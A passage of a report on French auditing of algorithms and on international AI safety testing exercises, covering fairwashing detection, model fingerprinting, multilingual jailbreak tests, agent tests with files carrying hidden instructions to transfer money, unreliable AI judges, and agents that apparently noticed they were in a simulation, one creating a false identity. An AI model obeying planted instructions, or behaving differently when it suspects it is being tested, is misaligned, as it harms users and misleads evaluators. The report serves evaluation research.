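| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The company has to alter about four times as many answers, but the full set is twice as large as the audit sample, so the chance that any one canary exposes the company only doubles. The hate speech result is poor because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds, so speed is not a problem. But the company still knows the full set and can try to make all of it look fair. If it does, only the canaries can expose it.

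Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer, Rottembourg and colleagues rely more directly on an independent source in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), which they have since rewritten. The auditor compares answers from the company's official audit channel with those on its public website. In their simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, while the auditor required 80%. By changing 32% of the negative answers for women, the company could pass an audit that used only the official channel.

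The public website did not state anyone's gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. Wrong guesses create some mismatches between the two sources even when the company is honest, so the auditor raises an alarm only when there are more mismatches than wrong guesses can explain. The auditor reserved 127 of its 750 queries for the comparison and detected the cheating 70% of the time. The method fails if the company supplies the estimate of the guesses' accuracy, because it can then pass off its changes as wrong guesses. It also fails if the company recognises the auditor on the public website.

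Regulators could also pool their work. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024), which Rottembourg also co-authored, found that collaboration generally makes audits more accurate, but that closely coordinating the queries often makes them less accurate as the number of auditors grows. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines what happens when one of the auditors is secretly helping the platform.

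### Recognising which model answers

An auditor who could tell two models apart could catch a company that answers the audit with a different model from the one serving its customers. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), another joint Inria and PEReN paper, studies the closely related problem of how the owner of an image classifier can tell whether a competitor has copied it.

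They proposed a simple test. The owner picks images that its own model gets wrong and checks whether the other model gives the same wrong answers. An exact copy always will. Suppose instead that the models are unrelated, that each is right on 90% of images and that they disagree on 15%. If they disagree on an image that the owner's model gets right, the other model must be wrong, so this can happen on at most 10% of images. The other disagreements, at least 5% of all images, must fall among the 10% that the owner's model gets wrong. An image from that group therefore reveals the difference at least half the time, compared with 15% for a random image.

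On two existing sets of test cases, this method did about as well as much more complicated ones. The authors took this partly as a sign that the field needs harder tests.

An auditor would face more difficulties than the owner in this study, who has full access to one of the models and knows the correct labels. A regulator may have neither. Companies also update their models for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. The queries must also not look suspicious, a problem that *FBI* (2022), by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, had already partly addressed by showing that ordinary, unaltered images are enough to identify a model, sometimes fewer than ten of them.

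### What access would help, and what companies object to

Each of these defences depends on something the company does not control, such as private labels or a public website. The law could make such sources easier to use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want auditors to have a right of access to public interfaces, because the Digital Services Act and the AI Act focus on dedicated audit channels. They also want rules against obstructing the collection of public data. Regalia had already raised the subject in Inria's 2023 submission to the media regulator Arcom, *Réponse à la consultation publique sur l’accès aux données des plateformes*, which called researchers' access to platform data a central issue.

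Inspectors could check more if they had access to the model itself. They could run it on their own computers, where the company could not alter the answers, and could try to formally verify small models. They would still have to confirm that customers get the same model. Companies could instead supply a cryptographic certificate, which proves a property such as fairness without revealing the model. This protects trade secrets, but it can require a lot of computing power and the company's active cooperation.

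Companies object mainly on grounds of privacy and trade secrecy, according to *P2NIA*. These concerns can be genuine, because a lender's records contain sensitive personal data and a competitor could profit from a leaked model. But PEReN, which has joined regulators' meetings with platform engineers, reported that some technical objections were strategic and had no real technical basis, and that companies' presentations were sometimes incomplete or biased. Hidden queries would at least weaken the trade-secret objection, because the auditor reads no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

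## INESIA's tests and Inria's share in them

Inria and PEReN have mostly studied audits of algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions. A language model answers in sentences, so a person or another model must also judge whether each answer is safe. France has worked on this problem in joint exercises with other countries. According to Boursorama, INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, just over 22 months after its launch.

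### The international network

France belongs, through INESIA, to the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network organises the exercises, and in each one several institutes test the same models.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes held the first exercise in October and November 2024, without France. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on existing sets of questions, one of which covered fourteen languages. The network's members acknowledged that some questions were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but they used them because the aim was to learn how to run a test together.

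France joined the second exercise, on languages, and the third, on AI agents.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary issued for a meeting in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. INESIA had launched less than two weeks earlier, so the French contributors probably began this work before the institute existed.

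*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions, 148 concerned private information, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each institute graded answers in languages its staff knew. A third language model also graded the answers, but the human grade stood when the two disagreed.

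On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and worst when the prompt was a trick. The report calls them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. This keeps a French public body from openly grading a French company, but it means the results can't help anyone choose between the two products.

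In French, both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the ordinary prompts. Of the trick prompts, they handled over 90% of those that disguised forbidden words, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. Scores in French and English differed by only about one percentage point on average, but French scores were 8 to 10 points lower on the trick prompts and 6 to 8 points higher on some questions about private information.

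Some answers passed only because the model lacked the ability to do the task. In one French test, the model had instructions to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, and the user asked it to decode a sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country and so broke no rule, but a more capable model might have decoded it correctly and failed the test.

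### AI agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a file search, to carry out a task. The third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025, tested agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the one on cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to align the participants' approaches to testing agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

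Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the Singapore strand in detail. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. The tasks were of these types:

- 93 malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent passed only by refusing outright;
- 38 harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger;
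- 25 harmless requests that were vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, far below the rates in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Seah and colleagues see this as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

Agents failed a test if they did something dangerous, but also if they refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, they failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. Agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that graded the Farsi results suspected that the agents were just worse at following such instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

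Model A passed 51% of the tasks in French and 60% in English. Model B passed 35% in French and 24% in English. Treating the tasks as independent random samples gives each difference a 95% margin of error of 10 or 11 points, so the first gap is within the margin and the second barely exceeds it. The French team also read through the agents' steps for a pattern but found nothing conclusive. A model might refuse to write a manipulative email in English and agree in French, or the other way round, depending on the exact wording.

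### Who did the French work

In the third exercise, France supplied 13 fraud tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for agents. It also graded the French results, wrote the section on them and ran a variation of the test with another model, which it hosted itself.

The variation changed the instructions to the AI judge, which originally asked it to identify the type of task before grading the agent. The testers already knew the type, so the French team removed that question. It also added one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps to distinguish a cautious agent from a broken one. This was a proof of concept, and the main safety results do not include it.

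It is unclear whether Inria took part in any of this. Both reports credit the French sections to "France AISI" and list contributors by name without their employers. LNE is a plausible candidate because it tests language systems professionally, but an Inria or PEReN researcher could also have redesigned the judge's instructions. By contrast, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Data61, part of the national research agency CSIRO, as a source of Australia's technical expertise.

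A related question is how much control France had over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten member institutes in the three exercises and finds that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. It distinguishes between setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm, and contributing tasks or languages under rules set by others. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of its running a model.

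Most of France's work also consisted of contributions. The variation was an exception, because the French team ran a model through the whole set of tasks and changed the grading itself. This is good evidence that France can repeat such a test without Singapore. To call an evaluator independent, Adan and colleagues would require more, including freedom to publish and lasting resources.

### How much depends on the grader

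Human grading is slow, so any institute that wants to test many models will be tempted to use an AI judge instead. The table below gives the Japanese team's figures from the two exercises, which show how much that choice can change the result. In each row, the people and the judge graded the same answers.

| What they graded | Passed by people | Passed by AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| First chatbot, 400 answers in Japanese | 319 | 359 |
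| Second chatbot, 400 answers in Japanese | 370 | 389 |
| One agent, 25 tasks in English with a hidden instruction | 21 | 7 |
| Other agent, 25 harmless but risky tasks in English | 7 | 18 |

The judge agreed with the human graders on whether the first chatbot's answers were acceptable in 90% of cases, but it missed 40 of the 81 answers that people had found unacceptable. For the second chatbot, it missed 19 of 30. Because most answers are safe, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss half of the unsafe ones. For a safety test, the share of unsafe answers caught is therefore a better measure of a judge than overall agreement.

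Judges often accepted an answer as safe because it opened with a warning, even when harmful advice followed. They also made cruder mistakes. In a French test, a judge ruled that a chatbot had kept the password "Delta012" secret, although the chatbot had replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012".

Human graders also disagree with each other. An English grader and a French grader saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the advice detailed enough to be usable. In the agent exercise, graders argued over whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was a leak. Model A's reported pass rate in English also differs, from 57% in the Canadian section to 60% in the French one, perhaps because the teams treated ungradable cases differently.

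The institutes learned from the second exercise, in which human graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have inflated their agreement with the judge. In the third exercise, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts off the main grading sheet and used two judges instead of one. The French team also argued that a single pass rate for all types of task is extremely difficult to interpret. In the Japanese team's figures, one agent passed 33% of the malicious requests in English but only 8% of the tasks with a hidden instruction. A company using that agent to read incoming email would need to know the 8% figure.

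### Can such tests show that a model is safe?

A single test run can easily give a misleading result. The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity strand, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. Two models each had ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles, which involved finding a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so with 39.

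The main results on languages and on fraud and leaks all come from single runs. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, a single run will probably fail, but an attacker who tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

Faults in the test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. On the easier puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and that error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Some design choices mattered less than the testers had expected. Removing one of the agent's tools, rewording its general instructions or doubling the amount of text it could produce made no significant difference.

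Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity, used it to apply for a social security number, then warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. It is hard to know whether it would have refused in real life. The auditors in Inria's research with PEReN face a similar problem when a company recognises their queries. The network's remedy is to build more realistic tools, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it as models improve.

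These tests depend on the evaluators having access to the model. Both models in the language exercise had downloadable weights, the internal numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run them. INESIA cannot download the most advanced American systems. Saillofest (2026) reports in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* that in September 2026 Washington refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models to independent evaluation. The American government was to have access first. INESIA may therefore have to wait for a model's release and then test it as an ordinary customer, too late to influence the decision to release it.

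Even a good test's results soon go out of date. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 before February 2025 and published the full evaluation report that June, by which time a developer could have changed or replaced either model. Both reports present the results as indicative and emphasise the methods, which can be applied to later models. Translated prompts, grading guides and checks on AI judges keep much of their value, and the third exercise reused lessons from the second within months.

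That is a fair defence of the exercises as research, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide about a particular model already on sale. The regulator needs repeated runs on the current version, graded by people who know the intended use, and someone to repeat the work after each major update. LNE's experience suits the routine part of this. How far an AI judge can replace human graders is still a research question, which Inria's new Evaluation of AI programme could usefully take on.
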